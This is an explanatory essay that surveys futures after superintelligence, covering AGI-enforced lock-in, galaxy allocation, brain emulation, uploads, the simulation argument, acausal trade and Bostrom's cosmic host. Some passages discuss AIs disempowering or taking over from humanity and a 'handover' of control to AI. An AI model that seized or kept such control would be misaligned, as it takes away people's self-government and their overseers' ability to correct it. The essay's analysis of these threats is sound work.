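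Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, raises the more serious objection that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies and changed how others used them. Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

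Kulveit and colleagues propose forms of resistance, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AIs may own. But they expect most such limits to be stopgaps. The more a rule limits wealth, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't.

People have the most power to resist while labour still earns 60% of income, but at that stage few of them have lost anything. In one of Kulveit and colleagues' simplified models, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. By the time most people had a strong reason to strike, a strike might achieve little. Jedlička's point about expectations is important here, because people who believe a forecast can act on it early. Resistance could therefore succeed, but many people would have to give up real benefits to avoid a loss they hadn't yet felt.

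### Arrangements that never end

In both of these cases, people might hope to regain power later. Lock-in would remove that hope. MacAskill describes how a dominant government, or several governments that had signed a treaty, could preserve a constitution indefinitely:

- They train an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
- They give it authority over the machines that serve as police and soldiers.
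- They store copies of it in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
- As the working AGIs learn and change, they reload the original to check that its successors still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions of this kind could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

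An obvious objection is that nothing in history has lasted like that. Empires fall, and children reject their parents' beliefs. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable until the ball settles into a slot. The comparison shows only that change can stop, but he also explains why it might. Regimes change because leaders die or make mistakes, new inventions upset their plans, and rivals attack them. Advanced technology could let leaders live indefinitely and plan much better, and eventually there might be nothing important left to invent. A regime that designed its citizens could make them loyal from the start, so it wouldn't need to spy on them.

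All these sources of change would have to stop, though, and a single surviving rival might restart change. The stored original answers Borretti's worry about drifting values better than appealing to the AI's cleverness does. But a constitution written in 2040 would offer little guidance on the problems of the year 1,000,000, and its meaning could shift a little each time the original AGI extended it to a new case.

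A regime doesn't need to solve all this at once. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for the next 20, then for 40, and so on. The regime never has to be perfectly secure, as long as its security improves fast enough. If the risk of losing power stays at 10% in each period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

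Lock-in could also protect human politics. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the very long run, if AGIs enforce institutions based on the founders' liberal ideas. People might then elect and dismiss governments for millions of years, and no dictator could stop them. They would also have to live with any mistakes in the parts of the constitution that they couldn't amend.

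### Who gets the galaxies

The division of space could be an early and lasting case of lock-in. MacAskill estimates that within minutes or hours the Sun produces enough energy to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy. If stars are also much easier to defend than to capture, whoever gets them first can keep them.

Who ends up owning the stars and galaxies would depend heavily on the rule for handing them out. If whoever reached a star first could keep it, most stars would go to those with the most powerful launchers at the time. An auction would favour the rich, so a gap in wealth that hardly affected anyone's comfort on Earth could become a gap of millions of galaxies. Equal shares would give everyone alive half a galaxy, but leave nothing for people born later unless someone gave or sold them part of a share.

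Nesov thinks the most likely outcome, if AGI arrives soon, is that humans survive but AIs take nearly everything, which the essay calls permanent disempowerment. Even AIs that cared only slightly about people would keep them alive, because it would use so few of their resources. They would also have no reason to treat people badly. Farm animals suffer because people want something from them, but a superintelligence would have no use for humans. Life could be excellent within humanity's small share of the universe, but people could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because that would take more matter than they had.

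A small share could still be enormous, since one part in a billion of the reachable universe would be four galaxies. But Nesov's argument depends on the AIs caring about people by just the right amount. One reader replied that if the AIs cared a little less, people would die out, and if they cared a little more, they would share real power with people.

Other readers doubted that AIs would give up even a small share of their resources to spare humanity. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $10 billion fortune is less than $5, yet billionaires don't give $5 to everyone who would like it. Nesov answers that billionaires can't afford to meet every such request, whereas there is only one humanity to save. This is a fair reply, provided the AIs don't use up the Earth before they decide to save it.

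Nesov doesn't think this outcome is good and would prefer a long pause in AI development, which might let humanity keep far more. Some people in the AI industry are less troubled by the idea. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to someone building AI at a large laboratory who didn't want permanent disempowerment but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Others openly favour a "handover", in which humanity survives but an AI decides where civilisation goes. *AI 2040* ends with a limited handover of control over the most dangerous weapons.

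Teslo objects that even these optimistic visions leave people with little self-government. It is hard to say what democracy would mean if an AI set society's direction, and most of humanity has not consented to that. It is also unclear how anyone could verify beforehand that the AI was benevolent.

Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimates 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI, while the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied that he or the company supports a handover, but Williams thinks his writing suggests otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer. The only better alternative Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligence.

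Some politics could survive a handover to AI. People could still elect councils, raise taxes and argue about who gets the houses on the bay, but they couldn't vote themselves a larger share of the universe or replace the AI that set their share. Kulveit and colleagues compare a similar situation to that of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence over the countries they live in.

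Resources are finite, so someone or something will have to allocate them in every one of these futures, possibly without consulting any humans. People can insist on a part in those decisions while governments and companies still need their work, taxes and cooperation. If they wait until labour's share of income has fallen to 5%, they will have to rely on laws and institutions they set up earlier, or on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

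## Uploaded minds

Uploads could own houses, work for wages and vote, so they might argue about land and power much as we do. How soon a world of uploaded minds could follow superintelligence depends on neuroscience as well as AI.

### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain by any method, while an emulation does so by reproducing what happens inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

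The futurist Ray Kurzweil hopes to bring back his dead father using DNA from the grave, the memories of people who knew him, and 50 boxes of letters, music and bills, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). By this definition, the result would be a simulation, however much it sounded like his father.

Emulating a brain takes several steps:

1. Record neurons in living brains to learn how they respond.
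2. Preserve a brain, image it finely enough to see each synapse (a connection between neurons), and trace the wiring. The finished map is called a connectome.
3. Work out what each part does, such as how strongly one neuron affects the next.
4. Run the resulting model on a computer.
5. Give it a body, real or simulated, and compare its behaviour with the original's.

Preservation is further along than most of the other steps. In 2016, a team preserved every neuron in a rabbit's brain, according to Fortune (2018). The start-up Nectome then planned to offer people a similar procedure, which its founders described as "100% fatal". Sam Altman, one of its customers, said he assumed his brain would be uploaded. A preserved brain could be stored for a century while the other steps are developed, but nobody knows whether it would keep all the information required for them. In 2015 the neuroscientist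 Michael Hendricks called the prospect of reviving or simulating people from frozen tissue "an abjectly false hope".

The table shows how far researchers have got with mapping and recording.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, with checking under way in 2025 | About 80% of the brain |
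| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Small samples from patients |

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping a fly's brain would cost $14 million. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, so correcting the tracing software's mistakes costs about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report, treats a complete map as realistic at $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. Those budgets allow about $14 per mouse neuron and just over $1 per human neuron.

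Brain mapping could become much cheaper fairly soon. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, describes Google software that cuts the time people spend correcting maps about 80-fold. Researchers can also swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses, and label each neuron with its own combination of colours. Schons thinks these advances could produce a mouse map in about five years for $100 million. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would take up to 17 years and at least $7 billion. Scaling up from a mouse at today's equipment prices gives about $100 billion for the first human map.

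In October 2026, The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* reported on a project to bring high-speed brain imaging to more of biology. The $19 million is useful to the field but tiny compared with the cost of mapping a human brain.

### Why recordings are the bottleneck

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how strong each connection is or how quickly a neuron recovers after firing. Researchers need recordings from living brains to fill in these values, and nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal at once. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover about half the neurons for a few minutes, and only if the worm is held still. The report's summary concludes that experimental data is the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

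Recording neural activity is much harder in larger brains. According to Schons, researchers can record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second. A human brain would take about 17 trillion, or 860,000 times what researchers can record today. Recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, it would be enough for a whole mouse brain in about 40 years and a whole human brain in about 85.

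Recording activity throughout a living human brain may never be possible, because light doesn't reach far into the brain and electrodes damage it. Researchers hope to avoid this problem by studying small animals to learn rules for inferring how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. They could then apply those rules to a preserved human brain. Schons calls this approach speculative and thinks researchers have explored it surprisingly little.

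Research on fruit flies gives some reason for hope. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain in which every neuron had the same properties and the strength of each connection came from the wiring map. When they stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model's activity roughly matched that of a real fly feeding. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the virtual fly can't form memories, because nothing in the model changes with experience.

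That September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries signals to the body. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons. Within days, people online had connected the map to video games, and some worried that they were torturing an uploaded fly.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most of those with published code had no full loop from the senses to movement. The fly in the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and barely used its vision. In other projects, much of the behavior came from software trained on top of the map. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

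Even so, the simpler experiments suggest that much of a fly's behaviour comes from wiring alone. They are weaker evidence about people, because fly brains vary little between individuals, while what a mammal's cortex does depends much more on learning, which the fly models leave out.

Computers are closer to being ready. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. But they had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and they included only a fraction of the usual number of synapses. The simulation therefore tested computing power and did not reproduce any particular person's mind.

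### Can superintelligence speed this up?

Hard-takeoff stories often end with uploading because superintelligence is supposed to compress decades of neuroscience into a few years. Some of that work would go much faster, but some of it involves waiting for biological and chemical processes.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Designing microscopes and robots | Building thousands of them, and weeks of chemical treatment |
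| Tracing the wiring | Almost everything | Storing a billion or more terabytes of images |
| Working out what neurons do | Choosing experiments and simulating molecules | Growing neurons for months and watching them change |
| Running the model | Finding better algorithms | Making the chips |
| Checking the result | Designing the tests | Comparing the model with a living animal over months |

Checking an emulation is the hardest step to speed up, because an emulation might behave normally for an hour but go insane after a month. A computer that ran it 100 times as fast would get through that month in about seven hours, but researchers would still have to observe the living animal used for comparison for the whole month.

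The steps also have to happen roughly in order. Researchers would want a working mouse emulation before destroying a human brain, and they couldn't test one until they understood how mouse neurons change. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature. Scanning a mouse and testing its emulation would take months more, and the human scan would come after that. Even with unlimited intelligence and nothing going wrong, the sequence would probably take at least six months, and more than a year seems more likely.

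In *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the work of the same name cited earlier), Amodei guesses that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He doubts it could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments, which have unavoidable delays. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but will probably take longer than those 5 to 10 years, for social as well as technical reasons.

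Without assuming any such acceleration, Schons tentatively expects the first human brain emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate of a 50% chance by 2064. Schons's dates are roughly 20 to 70 years away, so if AI made all the remaining work ten times as fast, as Amodei expects for biology in general, the wait would be two to seven years. Amodei must therefore think that uploading is harder than Schons does, or harder to speed up.

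Schons doubts that AI's gains would carry through a process with dozens of interdependent steps. His forecast also concerns a generic human brain assembled from many people's data. An upload in the usual sense would have to keep one person's memories and personality, which he considers much more speculative.

A hard takeoff could be over before anyone had uploaded a mouse brain. Human uploads would come afterwards, perhaps within a few years if a superintelligence or its owners made them a priority. They might have little reason to, since nobody would need human minds to do the work by then.

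### Would uploads help people manage the transition?

Some people hope that copies of trusted humans could supervise AI during the dangerous period, or that emulations could give AI systems human values. Schons began studying the subject with similar hopes but is now less sure, because AI has advanced so fast. A human emulation would probably arrive after the AI it was supposed to supervise.

Emulation would also be expensive. Schons estimates that even a very simple model of a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs. If each cost $2 an hour to rent, one emulated person working at normal speed would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 for a well-paid human expert. If chips kept getting cheaper at the current rate and nothing else improved, the emulation would take 13 years to become as cheap as the expert. AI systems would also be getting cheaper during that time.

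An emulation might not deserve the trust that people placed in the original person. Alcohol, antidepressants and lack of sleep can change how a person thinks without rewiring the brain. Similarly, if the model's rules for learning were slightly wrong, the emulation of a careful judge might think like someone who was permanently drunk. Researchers would also have to find a trustworthy person willing to undergo a scan that would kill them.

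The case for emulation is stronger if governments agree to stop building more powerful AI for decades. There would then be time to develop and test uploads, and they would face less competition from AI. Otherwise, the main reason to create uploads would be that people wanted to be uploaded.

### Merging, stability or competition

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines gradually. In the 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that tiny devices in the brain will link it to computers during the 2030s. People would then do more and more of their thinking on computers until the biological part hardly mattered, so uploading need not happen on a single day.

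Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, but according to Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?*, most scientists expect any merger of humans and machines to come much later. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist known for the slogan "I am my connectome", has argued that uploading may never be possible. Kurzweil's version also requires devices that work safely inside living brains, which is in some ways harder than scanning dead ones.

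A merger wouldn't end scarcity. If two people rent extra thinking power and one can afford a thousand times as much as the other, a gap in wealth becomes a gap in intelligence. Voters might then demand a public supply of thinking power, much as they demanded public schools.

Karnofsky assumes a civilisation that already has "digital people", who may be copies of biological people. They needn't age or fall ill, and they can live anywhere that has power and computers. One person could try two careers by making a copy, or run at high speed to finish a project before a deadline.

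Such a civilisation could be extremely stable because software controls its surroundings. Founders who wanted a law to last forever could program the virtual world to return to last week's saved version whenever anyone repealed the law. The citizens would not remember the repeal and could not discover what had happened. The same method could protect a bill of rights or a dictator, so much of their politics would be about who controlled the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks digital people could make the world much better or much worse, depending on the rights they had at the start.

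Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a more competitive world of emulated people, or "ems". Hanson assumes that ems arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, that anyone with the money can run more of them, and that governments don't coordinate to prevent it.

Copying could drive an em's wage down to about the cost of the hardware that runs it. Suppose an em engineer earns $50 an hour and the hardware costs $10 an hour. An investor can copy the engineer, pay for the hardware and keep up to $40. Others do the same until competition drives the wage down to about $10. If the hardware then falls to $1, the wage falls with it. Even if most engineers refused to work for so little, copies of a single good one who accepted could fill every vacancy.

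Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. Ems work most of the time, in dense, very hot cities of computers, although their virtual homes can be pleasant because scenery costs almost nothing. A typical em thinks roughly a thousand times as fast as a human. Some copies work for a few hours to finish a task, then end or retire to a much slower speed. Biological humans can't compete for jobs, so they live on their investments, if they have any.

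Uploaded minds, or ems, would still face scarcity because every extra minute of their lives takes computing power, energy and cooling. They would also still have politics. If each em had one vote, a candidate could win by making a million copies just before an election. A city might instead give votes to groups of copies, which Hanson calls clans, but its citizens would have to agree on how many votes a large clan should get. Ems would also have to decide which copy keeps the savings and whether ending a copy is murder.

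Hanson's main assumption now looks wrong, because AI trained from scratch is far ahead of emulation. Ems would enter a labour market where AI already did most work for less than an em cost to run, so many couldn't earn even a subsistence wage and would be no better placed than biological people. The speeds also look optimistic for now. An em running at a thousand times human speed would have to run 120,000 times as fast as the Fudan simulation, with far more detailed wiring.

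The wage argument would still apply to any worker whom anyone could copy freely. A government could limit or tax copies, but it would need to know what was running on every large computer.

### Would anyone be in there?

An emulation might behave exactly like a person without being conscious. The philosopher John Searle has argued that a computer model of a brain needn't feel anything, just as a model of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

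One objection is that a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious, just as a simulated storm isn't wet. The usual reply is that thinking may be more like arithmetic, which a simulated calculator really does perform. The right program would be conscious if consciousness depends on how information flows through the brain, but might not be if it depends on the brain's chemistry or electric fields.

The philosopher David Chalmers supports the first view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with an electronic device that sends the same signals at the same times. They then replace the rest one by one. Your behaviour never changes, because every remaining neuron receives the same signals as before. If your experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded slowly, at some point you would be describing a bright red sunset while seeing almost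 nothing, though nothing was wrong with your reasoning. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that you would stay conscious.

This argument is good but not conclusive. It assumes that fading experience would be strange enough to rule out, and people have been wrong about the mind before. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, implies that an ordinary computer would have hardly any consciousness, even if it ran a perfect emulation of a brain.

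Whether emulations are conscious matters a great deal to whether this future should be called transcendence. If they aren't, humanity will have died out once everyone has uploaded. The economy could still grow and elections could still have winners, so nobody looking at the statistics would notice.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats this doubt as a wager. Suppose a healthy person can expect another 120 years thanks to better medicine, and uploading offers a 10% chance of 1,000 years and a 90% chance of death. Uploading gives 100 years on average, so it is a bad bet. A longer digital life or better odds would make it a good one, but the healthy person can usually wait and decide later. For someone with a month to live, even poor odds look attractive. Dying people would therefore probably be the first to upload. If AI could double human lifespans, as Amodei guesses, everyone else would have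 a reason to wait.

### Would it be you?

Even if an emulation were conscious, it might not be the person who was scanned. An essay in the Taipei Times (2019) imagines visiting an uploading clinic whose technology works perfectly. If the scan did no damage, you would get up from the table, and a digital person with all your memories would wake up on a computer. You would still have the same body and the same debts. If the clinic then offered to kill you painlessly, on the grounds that you now lived on the computer, you would probably object.

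A scan that destroys the brain produces the same digital person as one that leaves it intact, but no biological original remains to object. On the view that an upload is only a copy, a clinic that offers destructive scans kills its customers and creates convincing replacements.

Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argues that preserving a brain and later uploading it would cure death. His essay opens with a patient who has sudden symptoms from an otherwise inoperable aneurysm and is offered an untested operation. Such a patient might well accept a long interruption and a strange procedure if the person who woke up had the same memories and character. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* calls the underlying idea patternism, the view that a person is a pattern that could continue in another material.

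Two copies are a problem for patternism because both have an equal claim to be the original, but they aren't the same person as each other. The philosopher Derek Parfit's answer was that strict identity doesn't matter as long as someone in the future continues your memories, plans and character, which two people could do. This is a reasonable way to think about whether to be uploaded, but an original who survives the procedure has little reason to find it comforting.

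Kurzweil's gradual merger partly avoids this problem, because two rival candidates never exist at the same time. But if replacing the brain over 20 years preserves a person and replacing it in an hour doesn't, someone has to explain why the speed matters.

If uploads are conscious but aren't the people whose brains were scanned, they are more like humanity's children. Civilisation would no longer be biological, but every biological person would still have died. That could be a good future, but anyone who hoped uploading would let them live to see it would be mistaken.

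The first uploads wouldn't settle whether uploads are conscious or whether the procedure works, because an accurate emulation of someone who believed in uploading would sincerely report both, whether or not they were true. Courts would still have to decide whether the emulation could keep the original person's property.

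## Contact with simulators, aliens and other universes

Uploaded minds would still live in our universe and compete for its energy. A stranger kind of transcendence involves dealing with beings outside our universe, or so far away that no signal could ever pass between us. Few of the writers who take this seriously expect such beings to visit. They mostly argue that a very intelligent civilisation could work out what these beings want and might have reasons to act on it.

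### Are we already in a simulation?

Simulators would be the most direct case, because they could reach us whenever they liked. In 2003, Bostrom argued that anyone who expects our descendants to run "ancestor-simulations" should take this possibility seriously. These are computer simulations of people like the simulators' own ancestors, detailed enough for those people to be conscious. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, restates the conclusion, which is that at least one of three things is true:

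- Almost all civilisations at our level die out before they reach technological maturity, when they would have nearly all the technology that physics allows.
- Almost all mature civilisations lose interest in running ancestor-simulations.
- We almost certainly live in a simulation.

The argument rests on a fraction. If each history, real or simulated, contains about the same number of people, the share of people who are simulated is

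f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the share of civilisations that reach maturity, f_I is the share of those that run ancestor-simulations, and N is the average number each of them runs. The 1 stands for each civilisation's real history.

Suppose 1% of civilisations mature, 1% of those run ancestor-simulations, and each of those runs a million. Out of 10,000 civilisations, 100 mature and one runs simulations. That one civilisation produces a million simulated histories, compared with 10,000 real ones, so 99% of people are simulated. If it ran only a thousand simulations, the share would be 9%.

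A million may be a low estimate, because Bostrom calculated in the 2003 paper that a planet-mass computer could simulate the entire mental history of humanity using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

The argument doesn't establish which of the three alternatives is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the third a "substantial probability" but no number, and thinks most people who find one of the three obvious are overconfident. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites an earlier figure from Bostrom of about 20%.

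The formula doesn't account for differences in population between civilisations. If the 9,999 civilisations that ran no simulations each had a thousand times as many people as the one that ran a million simulations, only 9% of people would be simulated. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki proposed two fixes in 2011. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports serious mistakes in both and offers corrected versions, which it calls much less impressive than the originals seemed.

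*On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* makes the more basic objection that, to accept the argument, we must trust our evidence about the physical limits of computers while doubting our evidence that we are made of flesh and blood. Bostrom's reply to a similar objection is that his three-way conclusion holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the third alternative is true, and if we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument works. This defends the conclusion against doubts about physics, but it doesn't show that we should ignore our apparent bodies when we estimate whether we are simulated. Bostrom argues that we should ignore them because simulated people would also seem to have bodies, so we can't use that evidence to tell whether we are simulated.

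The computing power needed to simulate a whole universe is less of a problem. Simulators would need to fill in only what somebody was looking at, as video games do, and they could edit the memory of anyone who noticed a mistake. They would need more computing power if simulated civilisations ran simulations of their own, which could contain further simulations. Bostrom suggests that simulators might stop a civilisation from using too much computing power, or end the simulation soon after the civilisation began to do so, perhaps keeping the people in it. A civilisation that had just built superintelligence would be an obvious candidate for either response.

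Physics experiments probably couldn't settle whether we live in a simulation. Some physicists have proposed looking for signs of a grid in the pattern of high-energy cosmic rays, but advanced simulators would have little reason to use such a crude grid. Our own progress could provide indirect evidence. If humanity came close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight, it would seem less likely that almost all civilizations die out before that stage. It would seem more likely that mature civilizations almost never simulate their ancestors, or that we are in a simulation ourselves. A safe transition to superintelligence would therefore be some evidence that we are simulated.

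Even then, the simulators might never contact us. Bostrom advises people who may be living in a simulation to brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind to others.

### Trading with someone you can never meet

Suppose two civilisations are so far apart that the expansion of the universe prevents them from ever exchanging a signal. One wants as much music as possible to exist and the other wants as much forest, including in places they will never see. Each can produce 100 units of what it wants by using all its resources for its own goal. But some of each civilisation's resources suit the other's goal better, so by giving up 10 units of what it wants, it can produce 30 units of what the other wants.

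| | Forest civilisation helps | Forest civilisation doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Music civilisation helps** | 120 each | Music 90, forest 130 |
| **Music civilisation doesn't help** | Music 130, forest 90 | 100 each |

Acausal trade is cooperation between civilisations that cannot talk to each other and so cannot sign a contract. Each predicts what the other would do and acts on the prediction. The forest civilisation might work out what kinds of civilisation exist and help those it predicts would help in return.

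Suppose its predictions are right with probability p. The music civilisation then gets 90 + 30p on average if it helps and 130 − 30p if it doesn't, so helping is better if p is above two-thirds. People can't predict unknown aliens nearly that accurately. A superintelligence might, but the alien would be trying to predict the superintelligence's predictions at the same time, and neither could check that the other had helped.

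The obvious objection is that the music civilisation can't affect the forest civilisation. According to causal decision theory, a choice should be judged only by its effects, so the music civilisation should save its 10 units. The usual reply is a thought experiment about an exact copy of you in another room. You both face the choice in the table, and because you think identically, you will choose identically. If you help, you both get 120, and if you don't, you both get 100. Helping looks sensible even though your choice doesn't cause the copy's.

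Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, because it recommends whichever act would be the best news. But it can lead to strange recommendations. Suppose a gene causes both a love of chess and an early death. The theory seems to recommend giving up chess, because doing so would be good news about your genes, even though it wouldn't change them. Defenders of the theory have answers to such cases, and philosophers have been arguing about them for more than fifty years. Superintelligence may not resolve the disagreement, because two very intelligent AIs could start with different decision theories and each see no reason to switch.

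### Cooperation across a large universe

Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a form of cooperation that doesn't require predicting any particular partner. A large enough universe, or a collection of universes, would contain many civilisations that reason roughly as we do but want different things. If we decide to help others with their goals, that is evidence that many of them will too. Oesterheld concludes that we should act partly on a compromise between our values and theirs. Other writers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

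Whether helping is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the universe. Suppose there are a million music civilisations and a million forest civilisations, and one music civilisation's choice to help makes each of the others 0.1 percentage points more likely to help. On average, about a thousand more music civilisations then help, giving up 10,000 units of music, and about a thousand more forest civilisations help, adding 30,000 units. The 10 units that the first civilisation gives up hardly matter in comparison. With only two civilisations, its choice would have to make the other at least 33 percentage points more likely to help for the expected gain to make up for those 10 units.

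The result depends on how similarly civilisations with different values reason. If a music civilisation's choice were more than three times as informative about other music civilisations as about forest ones, helping would result in less music overall. Causal decision theorists would reject the calculation in any case.

Another objection is that the demands of so many partners would cancel out. For every civilisation that wants more forest, perhaps another wants less. But the demands would cancel exactly only if opposite goals were equally common and their supporters equally powerful, which seems unlikely. Evolution might favour some goals almost everywhere, and a civilisation could concentrate on things that many others want and few oppose. A superintelligence would help it guess what those things were, but would have only one example of how intelligent life develops, plus whatever it could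 simulate.

Some people hope to use a similar trade to protect humanity from AI. If humans keep control of the future in some universes, they could simulate AIs that had just taken over and reward the ones that spared their humans. An AI that really had taken over in another universe couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If sparing humanity would use a billionth of its resources, a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth 1% of those resources would be worth ten times what it gave up. But the AI might be much better than people at telling which universes were real, and other simulators might reward it for something else.

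*AI 2040* includes acausal trade in a scenario that its writers hope will influence policy. They have some reason to think officials will read it, since Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But in a forum thread about the AI Futures Project's new scenario, a reader who complained about acausal trade suspected that much of the scenario was too "out there" for people who work on ordinary politics. Another reader guessed that politicians' staff would read it, and that it would make its authors more likely to be asked for advice. The plan's treaty and chip inspections don't depend on acausal trade being real.

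### Joining a cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) combines several of these ideas. The "cosmic host" is whatever being or group has the most influence over everything that exists. It might include simulators, superintelligences, civilisations that span galaxies, or a god.

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. We may be in a simulation. If space is flat or open, much the same everywhere and doesn't loop back on itself, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories of physics also imply vast numbers of other universes. Bostrom doesn't rely on there being aliens in the part of the universe we can see, which he considers arguably unlikely.

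The simulation argument relies on the fraction of people who are simulated, which is undefined if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people. Bostrom suggests counting the simulated and unsimulated people within a sphere and taking the value the fraction approaches as the sphere grows.

The host's members might share norms, either because advanced civilisations tend to develop similar values or because they cooperate by modelling one another's choices. Even members in conflict might want a referee. The host could then use acausal trade, on a much larger scale, to influence places it can't reach. If its members predicted that we would respect their wishes, they might do more of what we care about in their own regions.

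Bostrom compares humanity to a new immigrant, who may have a moral reason to obey laws they had no part in making, even mildly harmful ones. He adds that newcomers shouldn't insist on whichever voting system suits them. The host might give one vote to each civilisation, one to each joule of energy, or more votes to earlier arrivals. Bostrom recommends building superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates and contributes without trying to impose its own values everywhere.

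People today don't know what the norms are and can't do much about them beyond Earth. A superintelligence might do better on both counts, so the host may want us to build one, provided it would cooperate. Most humans would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred, which is promising because a being satisfied with a modest share is easier to bargain with. If alignment failures usually produce AIs that always want more, the host has a reason to want alignment solved. But if most of its members began as misaligned AIs with the same goal, they might welcome another.

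A host that thinks in billions of years would hardly care when superintelligence arrives, but Bostrom suspects it would dislike delays that might become permanent. If a leading company paused for six months to check its safety measures, its competitors would eventually catch up and the pause would end. A worldwide moratorium, backed by new agencies and growing public hostility, could be extended repeatedly. The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* is closer to such a moratorium, although its purpose is to build superintelligence more safely.

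If the universe is infinite, there is a fairly good case that powerful beings exist somewhere, but the case that they share norms is much weaker. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another, have no interest in distant places, or shut down for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If one civilisation is much stronger than the rest, the norms might just be orders it gives the others.

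The most practical objection is that nobody knows what the host wants. Bostrom replies that we can still ask how our choices would look to an outsider, and keep some resources in reserve until we know more. This is reasonable advice, partly because modesty and cooperation would probably be good policies even if no host existed. It is harder to justify building superintelligence sooner on those grounds, since hurrying could be disastrous for people alive now. Bostrom says only that the host "may" prefer earlier superintelligence, and that it might accept delays that help with alignment if they don't put the creation of superintelligence at risk.

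### Civilisations that turn inward

In a 2012 paper, the futurist John Smart set out the transcension hypothesis, that advanced civilisations move into "inner space" instead of spreading across the galaxy. They would run their minds on ever smaller, denser and more efficient hardware, until their surroundings resembled a black hole. This would explain why we see no sign of them.

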